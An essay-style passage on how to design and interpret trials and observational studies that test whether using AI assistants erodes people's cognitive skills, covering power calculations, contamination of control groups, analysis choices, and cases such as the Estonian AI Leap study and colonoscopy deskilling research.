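Researchers can test people several times, estimate each person's rate of change (the slope), and compare the average slopes of the two groups. This uses more data than a single final test.

The length of the study matters more than the number of tests. *Effects of Study Duration, Frequency of Observation, and Sample Size on Power* (Raudenbush and Liu, 2001) gives a formula for this trade-off. Under this formula, if a study lasts twice as long with the same number of tests, the part of the variance in each person's estimated slope that comes from noisy tests falls to a quarter. Adding a third test halfway between the first and last doesn't reduce it at all, and going from two tests to five reduces it by only 20%. People also differ in how fast they really change, and more testing can't remove that variation. Adding people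 therefore always helps, even after extra tests have stopped helping.

Estimates for planned trials also show that longer trials need fewer people. *Markers of early changes in cognition across cohorts of adults* calculates how many people with Down syndrome, who have a high risk of Alzheimer's disease, a trial would need to detect a 30% slowing of their decline. With yearly tests, a two-year trial would need 524 people in each group. Testing every six months would reduce this to 419, while extending the trial to three years would reduce it to 210. *Determining clinically meaningful decline in preclinical Alzheimer disease* estimates that a trial of a drug that slowed decline by 25% would need 2,000 people in each group over four years, or about 600 over six. Both populations decline faster than healthy adults, so a trial of an AI assistant would need more people than these estimates.

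A slope is a good summary only if the difference between the groups grows in proportion to time. Morgan, White and Frost (2023), in *How important is the linearity assumption in a sample size calculation*, simulated trials in which it didn't, and found that the power could be far from what the researchers had planned. They cite a depression programme for cancer patients whose benefit appeared early in the trial and then stayed about the same. A model that estimates the difference separately at each visit can fit any pattern, but it has less power when the difference does grow steadily.

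Predicting the years after the trial is a bigger problem. Suppose researchers tested people yearly for three years, fitted a straight line to the difference between the groups, and extended it to ten years. All three invented assistants cause a true loss of 0.2 SD by year ten. The researchers would predict 0.2 SD for the assistant with the steady loss, about 0.6 SD for the one whose loss levels off, and zero for the one whose loss is delayed. Frequent tests could have shown that the second loss was slowing down, but no test in the first three years could have detected the third.

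Researchers can reduce the effect of practice on repeated tests with a run-in period, in which participants take the tests a few times before the measurements that count. Duehring, Ong and Edland (2024), in *Longitudinal Studies of Cognitive Aging*, analysed 1,094 people with mild cognitive impairment and found that the signal-to-noise ratio for yearly change was 2.4 times as high after a run-in. That would cut the number of participants needed by about 80%. The reduction would probably be smaller for healthy adults, who decline much less.

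### The closest trial so far

The US POINTER trial, reported in *Structured vs Self-Guided Multidomain Lifestyle Interventions for Global Cognitive Function* (Baker, Espeland and colleagues, 2025), shows how precisely researchers can measure a slow change in healthy people. They randomly assigned 2,111 Americans aged 60 to 79, all at raised risk of dementia, to one of two programmes of exercise, diet and mental activity. One programme had 38 team meetings over two years and detailed goals, and the other had six meetings and general encouragement. Participants took tests of memory, planning and speed at the start and every six months, and 89% completed the last round.

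The trial was designed to have at least an 85% chance of detecting a difference of 0.030 SD a year. It found a difference of 0.029 SD a year in favour of the intensive programme, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.050. Both groups improved by much more than that, 0.243 SD a year in the intensive programme and 0.213 in the other, presumably in part because they were getting used to the tests.

US POINTER was about as precise as a trial four times its size that tested people only once, at the end. By a rough calculation, a two-year trial with the same tests would need about 6,400 people for a 90% chance of ruling out a steady loss of 0.02 SD a year. The basic formula gives about 26,000. Ruling out a loss of 0.01 SD a year would take about 25,000 people with the same tests. These figures are for the average of all the tests. US POINTER's intervals for planning, memory and speed were wider, so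 ruling out the same loss in each one would take about 1.7 times as many people.

The Alzheimer's Association has spent nearly $50 million on US POINTER so far, or about $24,000 per participant, according to its *Study Results* page. At that rate, a trial with 6,400 people would cost about $150 million. An AI trial should be cheaper because it wouldn't need dozens of coached team meetings, but it would still have to test thousands of people repeatedly. Recruitment for US POINTER was slow. The researchers contacted nearly 1.7 million people by post and through community groups, and about 17,000 responded. The first participant joined in May 2019, and the results came out in July 2025. *Powerful and Cost-Efficient Designs for Longitudinal Intervention Studies With Two Treatment Groups* (Moerbeek, 2008) gives a method for choosing the number of people, the number of tests and the length of a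 study together to get the most power for the money.

Other trials have run for longer. *Mediation of modifiable risk factors in two multidomain dementia prevention trials* covers two trials with more than 5,200 people aged 70 or over. One programme lasted three years and the other six to eight, and neither affected cognitive decline. But the control groups only went without extra help and didn't have to give anything up.

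### Cheaper ways to get a long follow-up

One option is to stop controlling who uses the assistant and keep testing the same people. Most of US POINTER's participants agreed to four more years of observation, and the Alzheimer's Association plans to spend more than $40 million over that period on following them and bringing the programme to more communities. *A Population Perspective on Prevention of Dementia* recommends such extensions, along with pooling data from several trials, because large prevention trials are so hard to fund. But it warns of selective dropout. Both selective dropout and the lack of an untreated group weakened the evolocumab extension. An extension of an AI trial with the same weaknesses could show whether an early loss persisted, but not what another four years of use had done.

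Researchers could also add cognitive tests to trials already under way for other reasons. *A call for comparative effectiveness research* gives the example of SPRINT, a large trial of blood pressure targets, whose researchers added measures of dementia and cognitive decline at a modest extra cost. A company that introduces an AI assistant to some randomly chosen teams before others could do the same by testing both groups without the assistant. The weakness is that the trial's main purpose determines when it ends. SPRINT stopped early because the heart results were already clear, although effects on cognition can take longer to appear. If an assistant saved its first users a lot of time, the company would want to give it to everyone within months, ending the comparison before a slow cognitive loss could show up.

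## What can make a harmful assistant look harmless in a trial?

Recruiting more people can't fix a flaw that makes the groups look alike, and in a non-inferiority trial a larger sample can make a harmful assistant more likely to pass. A trial of an AI assistant may have several such flaws at once.

### Control groups that use AI anyway

Contamination is the use of AI by people assigned to go without it. Suppose an assistant lowers its users' scores by 0.15 SD and the margin is 0.1 SD, so the assistant should fail. Everyone in the assistant group uses it, but so does half of the control group. The control group's average then falls by 0.075 SD, and the gap between the groups is only 0.075 SD, which is inside the margin. In general:

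measured loss = true loss × (share of the assistant group using AI − share of the control group using AI)

With 2,100 people in each group, the usual number for this margin, the assistant would pass about one time in eight. Without contamination, it would almost never pass. With contamination and 33,600 people in each group, it would pass 90% of the time.

The table applies the formula to other levels of use. The last column shows how many times more people a trial would need to measure the effect of using the assistant as precisely as a trial where everyone followed instructions.

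| Situation | Assistant group using AI | Control group using AI | How a loss of 0.15 SD appears | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone complies | 100% | 0% | 0.15 SD | 1× |
| Supervised lab (Middlebury) | 70% | About 0% | 0.105 SD | 2× |
| Half the controls use AI | 100% | 50% | 0.075 SD | 4× |
| Some of each group ignore instructions | 80% | 50% | 0.045 SD | 11× |
| Encouragement by email (Chile) | 62% | 51% | 0.017 SD | 80× |

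The Chilean figures come from Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*. He built an econometrics assistant inside ChatGPT from ten semesters of course materials and tested it on about 300 students at a selective university. The university's rules did not let him withhold it from anyone, so he emailed a random third of the students to encourage them to use it. He chose a third rather than half to limit how far word would spread. By the midterm exam, half of the students he had not emailed were using it too. Later in the term, 95% of one control group said they had used some general AI tool for studying.

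In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes kept AI use in the control group close to zero by having staff watch the students and making them put their phones away. Staff can do this for a 35-minute session but not for a year.

Contamination can make a harmful assistant look beneficial, not just less harmful. Suppose the assistant being tested is a tutor that lowers its users' cognitive ability by 0.15 SD, and 80% of the controls use an ordinary chatbot that lowers theirs by 0.25 SD. The controls then lose 0.20 SD on average, so the tutor appears to improve cognition by 0.05 SD. The tutor may well be the better choice for people who would otherwise use the chatbot, but the trial would not be evidence that it leaves their abilities intact.

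### People who hardly use the assistant

Low use in the assistant group also pushes the result towards no difference. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds trials in English schools, tested an AI lesson-planning tool called Aila with 464 teachers, measuring their planning time but not their skills. *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* reports that 81% of the teachers encouraged to use Aila did so at least once, and that use declined over the ten weeks. Use also declined in an earlier EEF trial of ChatGPT. The comparison group in the Aila trial was free to use other AI tools, so a trial of teachers' skills run this way would have had two problems, declining use in one group and access to AI in the other.

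"At least once" is also a very weak definition of use. It counts somebody who opened the assistant in the first week and never went back, and who had almost no exposure to it. Researchers should decide before the trial how much use counts, and measure it from logs where they can. Gallegos had to rely on students' own reports because his assistant did not track individuals.

### Analysis by assignment and by use

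Researchers can compare everyone who was offered the assistant with everyone who wasn't (an intention-to-treat analysis), or they can take account of who used it (a per-protocol analysis). Researchers did both in GAS, an anaesthetic trial, and got nearly the same answer, but the two analyses can give very different results.

Suppose again that 80% of the assistant group and 50% of the control group use AI, and that using it lowers scores by 0.15 SD. Comparing the groups as assigned gives a loss of 0.045 SD. Dropping everyone who ignored instructions, and so comparing the assistant group's users with the controls who abstained, can mislead because randomisation no longer makes the two sides comparable. Half of the people in each group would use AI whatever the researchers said, and they may differ from everyone else. They make up five in every eight of the users being compared and none of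 the abstainers. If they started 0.24 SD ahead of everyone else, the users would begin with an average lead of 0.15 SD, exactly enough to hide the loss. If they started 0.24 SD behind, the loss would look twice as large as it is.

A safer method keeps everyone in the analysis and divides the difference in scores by the difference in use. This gives 0.045 / 0.3 = 0.15 SD, which is the true loss. Economists call this an instrumental variables estimate. It assumes that assignment affects scores only by changing whether people use AI, and that being offered the assistant doesn't make anyone use AI less. The estimate is much less precise, which is why the table's last column rises so fast. It also applies only to people whose use depended on their assignment. The trial doesn't measure the loss among the half who would have used AI anyway, and they probably include the heaviest users.

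Gallegos's midterm results show how much the two kinds of analysis can differ. The students he had emailed scored 0.05 SD higher than the others, with an interval from a loss of 0.17 to a gain of 0.28. The assistant would therefore pass a test that allowed a loss of up to 0.2 SD. But the emails had raised the share of students who knew about the assistant by only 21 percentage points. When Gallegos allowed for this, the estimated effect of knowing about it was a gain of 0.25 SD, with an interval from a loss of about 0.8 to a gain of 1.3. We can conclude from the trial that the emails did little harm, but we learn almost nothing about whether the assistant did.

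When a trial tests whether a treatment works, analyzing people by the group they were assigned to is the cautious choice, because people who ignore their assignment make a benefit harder to detect. In a trial meant to show that an assistant is harmless, those people make harm harder to detect, which favors the sponsor. Analyzing people by whether they used the assistant is not enough either, because those who choose to use it may differ from those who don't, and this can hide a loss completely. Researchers should run both analyses and claim safety only if both confidence intervals for the loss stay below the margin, the largest loss considered acceptable.

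The EMA's draft guideline similarly calls for researchers to include everyone they randomised, and it discourages the default use of per-protocol analyses. But it also rules out simply counting patients under their original group when they have switched to the other group's treatment, as controls do when they start using the assistant. Instead, it describes estimating what would have happened if patients had not taken the extra or alternative medication. It also calls for researchers to state in advance how much switching they expect, then compare how often it happened in each group.

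Analysis by assignment still suits some questions. OpenAI used it for the study mode trial, in which students used the tool to different extents during nominal 40-minute sessions, and described the result as the effect of being offered study mode. That effect is useful to a university deciding whether to offer the tool, but a student who plans to use it every day needs to know the effect of using it.

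### Dropout and cheating

People who struggle without the assistant may not come back for a test they must take without it. If the weakest 5% of the assistant group left and everyone else stayed, that group's average score would rise by about 0.11 SD, so a loss of 0.15 SD would appear as 0.04 SD. Real dropouts are more mixed than this, and if struggling controls leave instead, the bias exaggerates the harm. Equal dropout rates don't rule out bias, because different kinds of people may have left each group.

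Filling in missing scores can hide harm further if the method draws both groups' missing scores from the same distribution, because this makes the groups look more alike. The EMA says researchers should not normally use such methods for the main analysis of a non-inferiority trial. A better approach is to keep testing people who have stopped using the assistant, and use their scores to estimate those of similar people who have left the trial. Researchers can also calculate how much the missing scores would have to differ between the groups to change the trial's conclusion. In GAS, they would have had to differ by about 7 IQ points.

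*The effect of AI-enhanced instruction on students' learning* (Azmat and Lobut, 2025) is a registered trial in the first year of high school. To discourage dropout, it gives the control group the same mathematics and French app without the AI component. This also prevents the researchers from mistaking the effect of extra study time for an effect of AI.

Cheating on the unassisted test hides a loss if people cheat more after getting used to an assistant. If 10% of the assistant group and 2% of the controls cheat, and cheating raises a score by 1 SD, the assistant group's average rises by 0.08 SD relative to the controls. A true loss of 0.15 SD would then look like a loss of 0.07 SD. In the Middlebury trial, students who had been allowed to use AI broke the rules of the first test more often.

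Removing people who cheated afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem. If the weakest people cheat most, excluding them raises the assistant group's average, as dropout does. The exclusions in the first fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues caused a similar problem in the opposite direction. It is better to prevent cheating by using a supervised room, locked-down computers and no phones. Online tests are cheaper, but researchers can't see what is on the desk beside the screen.

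### Expectations, novelty and updates

Everyone in the trial knows whether they have an assistant, and their beliefs about it could bias the result in either direction. People who expect AI to have made them lazy may give up sooner in the final test, which would exaggerate the harm. At the end of the Middlebury trial, both groups believed that access to AI raises test scores, and the controls believed the effect was larger than the researchers found. Controls who think they are at a disadvantage may try less hard, which would hide the harm, or work harder to compensate, which would exaggerate it. Researchers can ask people about their expectations before the test, pay them for correct answers to give everyone a reason to try, and hide group assignments from the markers.

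The effect of novelty is also hard to predict. New users may at first ask the assistant to explain things and enjoy studying more, then settle into asking for answers. A short trial would miss this harmful phase. Or they may try it on everything at first and then lose interest, as the teachers with Aila seem to have done, so that a short trial overstates the harm of ordinary use. Monthly logs of what people ask for would show which is happening.

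An update halfway through the trial mixes the effects of two models. Suppose the original model would have lowered users' scores by 0.15 SD over the full trial and its replacement has no effect. If the loss builds up steadily and then stays, users finish only 0.075 SD behind, and the original model could pass despite being harmful. If the later model were the harmful one, the trial would understate its harm instead, and a change near the end could put it on the market with a clean result based almost entirely on its predecessor. Developers could keep the original version running for participants until the trial ends. If they can't, researchers should at least record which version each person used and for how long.

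### Designs that help

No single design removes all of these problems, and each one answers a slightly different question.

**Randomised encouragement** suits places where nobody can ban AI. Researchers leave everyone free to use it and randomly encourage some people to use it more. This design estimates the assistant's effect on people who use it because they were encouraged to. If the encouragement barely changes use, the estimate is nearly useless, as the Chilean midterm shows.

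Researchers can also encourage students to use the assistant differently. Before the final exam, Gallegos sent three emails with ready-made prompts to about half of the students, chosen at random. The emails told them to ask for step-by-step reasoning and practice questions and to check the answers. These students scored 0.22 SD higher on the exam than the controls (interval 0.02 to 0.41), although a third of the controls had also seen the advice, about half of those through classmates. This design can test whether guidance improves learning, but not whether guided students learned more than they would have without any AI.

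**Staggered rollout**, such as a company introducing the assistant to randomly chosen teams before others, can measure the assistant's effect only while some people are still waiting for it, but it is easier to defend than withholding the assistant altogether. An EEF trial planned for 2027 uses this design to test a guide to Microsoft Copilot, with the control departments receiving the guide after the trial. According to EEF's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*, each college will also get £100, provided that its teachers don't pass the guide on. The payment is a sensible precaution against contamination, though it is easier to keep a guide private than to keep people away from ChatGPT.

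**Random assignment to versions** gives everyone an assistant but varies how it behaves. Participants needn't know which version the researchers expect to do better, so expectations matter less, and a developer could run the trial inside its own product with very large numbers of people. The design can show whether one version does more damage than another, but not whether either is safe. If the standard version lowers scores by 0.20 SD and the guided one by 0.12 SD, the guided version looks better by 0.08 SD but still fails a margin of 0.1 SD.

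Adding a group without AI solves this. EEF says that in one of three trials planned for English schools in 2027, researchers will compare guided and standard modes of Copilot or Google's Gemini with revision without AI, among 14- and 15-year-olds studying science. The pupils will take an unassisted test one to two weeks after a revision session. Another trial will compare biology lessons with and without AI and test pupils' recall about three weeks later. Pupils will use AI only a little in both trials, so the results will be better evidence about failure to learn than about the slow loss of a skill.

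A final period without AI separates a temporary dip from a lasting loss. Researchers test everyone as soon as the assistant is withdrawn, ask both groups to go without AI for, say, four weeks, and then test them again. If the gap between the groups is 0.20 SD at first and 0.05 SD four weeks later, most of the loss was temporary. Testing people later without this break can't separate the two, because anyone who keeps using the assistant has no chance to recover.

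When a trial asks people to stop using the assistant, those most dependent on it may be the least willing, so dropout becomes a larger threat. People who agree to stop may also use it anyway. A trial can randomly choose which users stop and let the rest continue. The difference between the two groups shows how much of the ability returns during a break. It can't reveal a lasting loss, because someone whose skill is gone for good does no better after four weeks off. A trial that recruits existing users and asks a random half to quit has the same limit. If the quitters don't improve, either the assistant never harmed them or the harm is permanent, and distinguishing the two requires a comparison with people who never used it.

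### The Renmin University trial

*An Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Use on Cognitive Abilities* (Chen and Yu, 2025) is a trial registered by researchers at Renmin University of China to test whether frequent reliance on AI affects how well people think independently. They planned to recruit 600 people, randomly allow 300 of them to use a language model on a set of cognitive tasks, and have the other 300 do the same tasks without one. To enforce the ban, the online platform would limit how often people could switch screens, but this wouldn't stop them from using a language model on their phones.

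The trial can't show whether using AI degrades cognition, because its main outcome is performance on tasks that the AI group does with AI, and the registered plan includes no later test without it. It will measure how much a language model helps with these tasks. Afterwards, all participants answer a survey about how often they use AI in daily life. The researchers could check whether frequent users in the group without AI did worse, but the trial doesn't randomise everyday AI use, so that comparison would be correlational. The registration, last updated in December 2025, gives an end date of 30 June 2026 and doesn't state the smallest effect the trial could detect.

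### The Estonian trial

The Estonian study is much larger and is supposed to last long enough to matter. It is part of AI Leap, which gives upper secondary students a version of ChatGPT designed to ask questions and hold back answers. The University of Tartu leads the study, working with Stanford University and OpenAI. OpenAI calls it a randomised controlled trial and says that nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 are taking part in testing the company's measurement suite.

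It is unclear who or what the researchers randomise. In October 2025 Jaan Aru, who leads the research, told a commission of the Estonian Academy of Sciences that an ideal study would randomly divide schools into those with the app and those without, but that political and ethical reasons made this impossible (minutes, Eesti Teaduste Akadeemia, 2025). Instead, he said, the researchers would track students' results over the school year, as education researchers traditionally do, and use machine learning to look for changes in students' conversations with the app, such as signs of motivation and reflection.

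Five months later OpenAI described a randomised trial, and Apolitical, a platform for public servants, also describes one. Neither says whether the researchers are randomising schools, classes, students or versions of the app, or what the comparison group does. The accounts could both be right if the researchers are randomising something narrower than access, such as how the app behaves. This is a guess, but it would fit Apolitical's statement that the trial examines "how, and under what conditions" the app affects learning. If it is correct, the trial can show which version is better for students but not whether the app is better or worse than no AI.

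A comparison group without AI would be hard to find. Before the programme, between 64% and 90% of Estonian students used commercial tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork. The app became available to all students at once in late January 2026, which ruled out a staggered rollout in the first year.

Many students barely use the app. Slides from TI-Hüpe (2026), as AI Leap is known in Estonian, show that the programme had invited 19,674 students by May 2026. Of these, 12,417 had opened an account and 5,705 (29% of those invited) used it that month. In a survey of 182 students, a common complaint was that the app asks too many questions, and some said that ordinary ChatGPT was better. *AI can help your kids do more than cheat at tests* (Olson, 2025) had warned before the launch that students might switch to another model if the app was too demanding. Take-up also varied between schools. *Tehisaru*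 (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, draws on visits to five schools and interviews with 33 students and teachers. It reports that people in some schools did not know how to create an account.

The slides put the number of students in the research study at more than 9,000, so OpenAI's figure of nearly 20,000 may be the number with access. A sample this large could still fail to reveal harm. Suppose researchers had offered the app to half of the 9,000, 29% of that half had used it, and it had caused its users a loss of 0.15 SD. Even if no control student used any AI, the average difference between the two halves would be only about 0.04 SD. If the researchers compared the halves as assigned, with a margin of 0.1 SD, the app would pass about three times in four.

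The researchers are using a broad set of measures, combining standardised tests with chat logs and tracking changes in motivation, persistence, learning strategies and self-regulation. But the app keeps changing, because its developers test it continuously against 19 criteria for good tutoring and adjust it when it falls short. They also plan to make its behaviour more flexible in the second year. This is a reasonable way to build a tutor, but a result covering the whole period will not show the effect of any one version.

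No results on learning are available yet. According to TI-Hüpe's slides, interim results are due during the 2026/27 school year and full results in 2027/28. When the Tartu team presented the study at a meeting in San Francisco in autumn 2026, OpenAI reported that the team had described how it was investigating AI's effects on cognition over time, but gave no findings. The programme is now expanding to new tenth-grade classes and vocational schools, with 38,000 students in all. Randomly choosing some of those schools to start a term later than others would have given the researchers the comparison that Aru said they could not have.

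## Can data on ordinary users fill the gap?

A trial long enough to detect a slow cognitive decline would be expensive, and many people in its control group would use AI anyway. But some people have already used assistants every day for years, and researchers could compare them with people who use AI little or not at all. In an observational study like this, researchers record what people choose to do instead of assigning them to groups. Such studies can cover years of real use and include the heaviest users, who would use AI even if a trial assigned them to go without it.

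They can also include far more people. With 500,000 users and 500,000 non-users, researchers could measure the gap in test scores to within about 0.004 SD. But suppose the users had started 0.1 SD ahead and AI had then lowered their scores by 0.1 SD. The two groups would now score the same, and the study would appear to rule out a loss of even 0.01 SD. A larger sample would not remove this error, which comes from a confounder, a trait that affects both who uses AI and how well people score.

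### Students who use AI because they are struggling

Lepp and Kaimre (2025), in *Does generative AI help in learning programming*, asked 231 students on a programming course at the University of Tartu how often they used AI chatbots. Students who used them more tended to get lower marks. Lepp and Kaimre think this is probably because weaker students rely more on study aids, in which case low marks would lead to AI use rather than result from it.

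This could easily happen in a hypothetical course where half of the students are strong and average 80 marks, and half are struggling and average 60. AI has no effect on anyone, but 60% of the struggling students use it often, compared with 30% of the strong ones. The frequent users then average about 67 marks and the others about 73. If AI had raised the frequent users' marks by three, they would still have averaged about three marks less than the others.

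The Tartu survey would be weak evidence of harm even without this problem. Few of the students used AI weekly, and the tools were poor by today's standards. In *How Proficient Is Generative AI in an Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Course* (2025), Lepp and Kaimre found that ChatGPT-3.5 did worse than the average student on the course's tasks. The Research in Estonia article *Frequent use of artificial intelligence may hinder students’ academic performance* mentions that struggling students may have turned to AI, but still concludes that the finding suggests over-reliance may hinder learning. The correlation doesn't favour either explanation. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes gave a random selection of students access to AI, which raised their scores on later tests taken without it.

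### What counts as using AI

*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) surveyed 666 people in the UK and reported that those who used AI tools more were worse at critical thinking. But the published questionnaire contains no test of critical thinking, only eight questions that ask people to rate themselves, for example on how often they compare information from several sources. People may rate themselves too low because they worry about relying on AI, or too high because AI has made them overconfident. *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading* (Dolan, 2026) nevertheless states that heavy users "perform worse on critical thinking assessments".

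The survey also measures AI use very broadly, as how often people use "AI tools (e.g., virtual assistants, recommendation algorithms)", which could include watching whatever a video site suggests. Gerlich recruited people through social media, and 48% of them reported having a doctorate, so they were not typical users. Younger people used AI more and rated their critical thinking lower, but they might have rated it lower even without AI.

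The paper's statistics are also inconsistent. The correlation between AI use and critical thinking is −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in the next. In a correction published in September 2025, Gerlich replaced a table that had duplicated another and said that the conclusions were unaffected. But the new table's figures for education's effect on demanding mental activities are still the same as the paper's figures for education's effect on critical thinking. These are different outcomes, so at least one of the results is presumably wrong.

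Poor measurement of use can hide harm as well as exaggerate it. Suppose half of a population uses AI heavily and this lowers their scores by 0.15 SD. If a fifth of the heavy users describe themselves as light users, and a fifth of the light users describe themselves as heavy ones, the measured gap shrinks to 0.09 SD, which would be within a margin of 0.1 SD. Developers' logs are more accurate than people's memories, but they miss any use of a competitor's product.

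### Changes that arrive at the same time

Researchers could compare people before and after AI arrived instead of comparing users with non-users, but other things change over time too. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many pupils had recently lost months of classroom teaching to the pandemic, and most teenagers had smartphones. A fall in exam results between 2019 and 2024 could come from AI, lost teaching or smartphones.

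The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills to AI has this weakness. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel. The software was used only on some dates, so doctors still did many examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the unassisted examinations that 19 experienced doctors did in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

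On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which let the clinics see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were 60 or over, and the fall remained. But the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, so the researchers could not fully check whether the two groups were alike.

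The examinations with AI don't show whether the doctors lost skill. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still a lower rate than they had achieved without it before it was introduced. Either a decline in their skill or new patients with fewer adenomas could have lowered detection by six points, with the software then recovering three.

The fall also varied a great deal between clinics. The figures for each clinic after AI arrived follow from the published totals.

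| Clinic | Before AI | After AI, without assistance | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That can explain why rates fell more at clinics 1 and 3 than at the others, but it can explain the fall in the average only if the whole first period was unusually good. Detection fell by 15.1 points among the five female doctors and 2.9 points among the 14 male ones, so those five accounted for about two thirds of the overall fall.

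The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they can't rule out that the doctors were simply hurrying. The same doctor's detection rate can vary by more than 10% with things like time pressure and fatigue, according to *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*. Random variation of this kind would largely cancel out across 19 doctors, but the effect of time pressure on all of them would not.

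In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that the doctors changed but question whether the change was harmful. They suggest that doctors who leave some of the spotting to software may give more attention to other parts of the examination. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as hypothesis-generating. Scientific American's *Early results are in—and they’re not good* is less cautious, and opens with the claim that reliance on AI "degrades the abilities of physicians and software engineers". *Augmentation or erosion*, a review published in October 2026, identified only the Polish study as direct evidence for physicians.

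### When the bias flatters technology

Reverse causation can also make a technology look protective. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 observational studies covering 411,430 adults over 50. People who used digital technology had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment. In studies that followed people over time, for about six years on average, users' rate of cognitive decline was 26% lower. These results contradict the "digital dementia" idea that a lifetime of using technology weakens the mind.

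But people whose memory is beginning to fail may give up technology or never take it up, which would make users look sharper than non-users even if technology did nothing for them. Research cited in *The Critical Moderating Role of Cognitive Function in Digital Inclusion* found that working memory and mental speed predict whether older adults adopt new technology. Benge and Scullin found that the association between technology use and better cognition survived adjustment for education, income and health, but they call for more research on the direction of causation. UT Austin, Benge's university, announced that technology use "appears to benefit cognitive health rather than harm it".

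A study of older people who use AI assistants would probably have the same bias. If users declined more slowly than non-users, a developer could present this as evidence of safety when it mostly showed that healthier people are more likely to use new products.

### Following the same people

Repeated measurements show where each person started, so a student who was already struggling before she used AI isn't counted as harmed by it. But people can start or stop using a technology because their abilities are changing. *Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* reports that older people who stopped shopping online had faster memory decline. Stopping may have hastened the decline, or the decline may have made shopping online too difficult. Relating behaviour at one visit to later changes helps only if the decline had not already begun. Jolakoski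 and colleagues add that such studies don't automatically separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations or from practice at the tests.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of using detection software. It tests for a lasting loss more directly than the Polish study, because the doctors no longer had the software in the final phase. Across 5,013 examinations, the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth in the bowel) of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7% of patients before, 31.5% with the software and 30.0% afterwards. The researchers concluded that they had observed no deskilling.

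The trial was designed to detect an improvement of five percentage points, not to rule out a loss. For the six experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower in the last phase than in the first, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%. So a lasting loss as large as the fall in the Polish study looks unlikely, but a loss of five percentage points remains possible. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different measures of detection.

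Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors may have had a temporary dip because they were still using AI on other days, in which case both results could be right. But the Norwegian study had no group of doctors who never used the software. The seven less experienced doctors did their final examinations about 17 months after their first ones, on average, and might normally have improved in that time. The software could therefore have slowed their learning even though their detection rate stayed steady. Some of them also did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

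Pedersen and colleagues describe a similar problem in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unassisted detection did not decline after the software was introduced. Over three years, doctors could improve for other reasons, which could mask a loss of skill.

### Sudden changes in access

A natural experiment is an event that changes who has access to AI for reasons unrelated to their abilities. Suppose one school district introduces an assistant and a similar one nearby does not. Average scores on a test without AI rise from 50 to 53 in the first district and from 48 to 53 in the second. The final scores are equal, but the first district gained three marks and the second gained five, so the estimated loss from the assistant is two marks.

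Comparing the districts' gains removes the effect of any fixed difference between them and of anything that affected both equally, such as recovery from the pandemic. This assumes that they would otherwise have improved at the same rate. With only two districts, a new mathematics curriculum in one could be mistaken for an effect of AI, so researchers need many districts that introduce the assistant at different times. The Polish clinics couldn't provide this comparison, because all four introduced the software within 19 days of each other and the suspension of screening affected them all. If two had waited a year, researchers could have checked whether detection fell at those clinics too.

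The release of ChatGPT was sudden, but it reached almost everyone at once. Researchers can still compare tasks that AI could do with tasks that it couldn't, as in the study of an online learning platform where supervised test scores fell. The pandemic or smartphones would probably have affected both kinds of task, so they are less likely to explain a change concentrated in one.

Bans and outages are harder to use. Banning AI on school computers doesn't stop pupils from using it on their phones. Even a perfectly enforced ban couldn't reveal a permanent loss of skill, and neither could a trial that asks users to quit. An outage usually lasts for hours, so it could show how badly people cope without an assistant but not whether they have permanently lost a skill. Outages may be most useful for measuring temporary drops in performance in jobs where such drops are dangerous.

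### Outcomes that AI should not affect

A negative-control outcome is one that AI could not plausibly have changed. If heavy users of AI also do worse than other users on it, the groups probably differed for some other reason. For students, a good choice is an exam they took before they had access to AI. If heavy users were already 0.2 SD behind on that exam, a gap of 0.2 SD today is poor evidence of harm. If they were level, hidden differences are less likely, but something else in their lives may have changed after the exam.

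The Polish study contains a rough version of this test. Advanced adenomas are mostly large, so doctors are less likely to miss them. If the second group of patients had been healthier, the doctors should have found fewer advanced adenomas, but they found about the same number per patient (0.063 compared with 0.062). This favours a loss of skill over a change in patients only slightly, because a healthier group with a fifth fewer advanced adenomas would have had about 0.05 per patient, which the study could not distinguish from 0.062.

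Basic abilities such as working memory could also serve as negative controls. Cash and colleagues, whose review Dolan summarises, argue that these abilities are much harder to change than learned skills. If programmers who use AI heavily do worse both at programming and on a memory test, they may have been weaker before they started using AI. But this check assumes that AI doesn't damage memory, so it can't be used to test whether it does.

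### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

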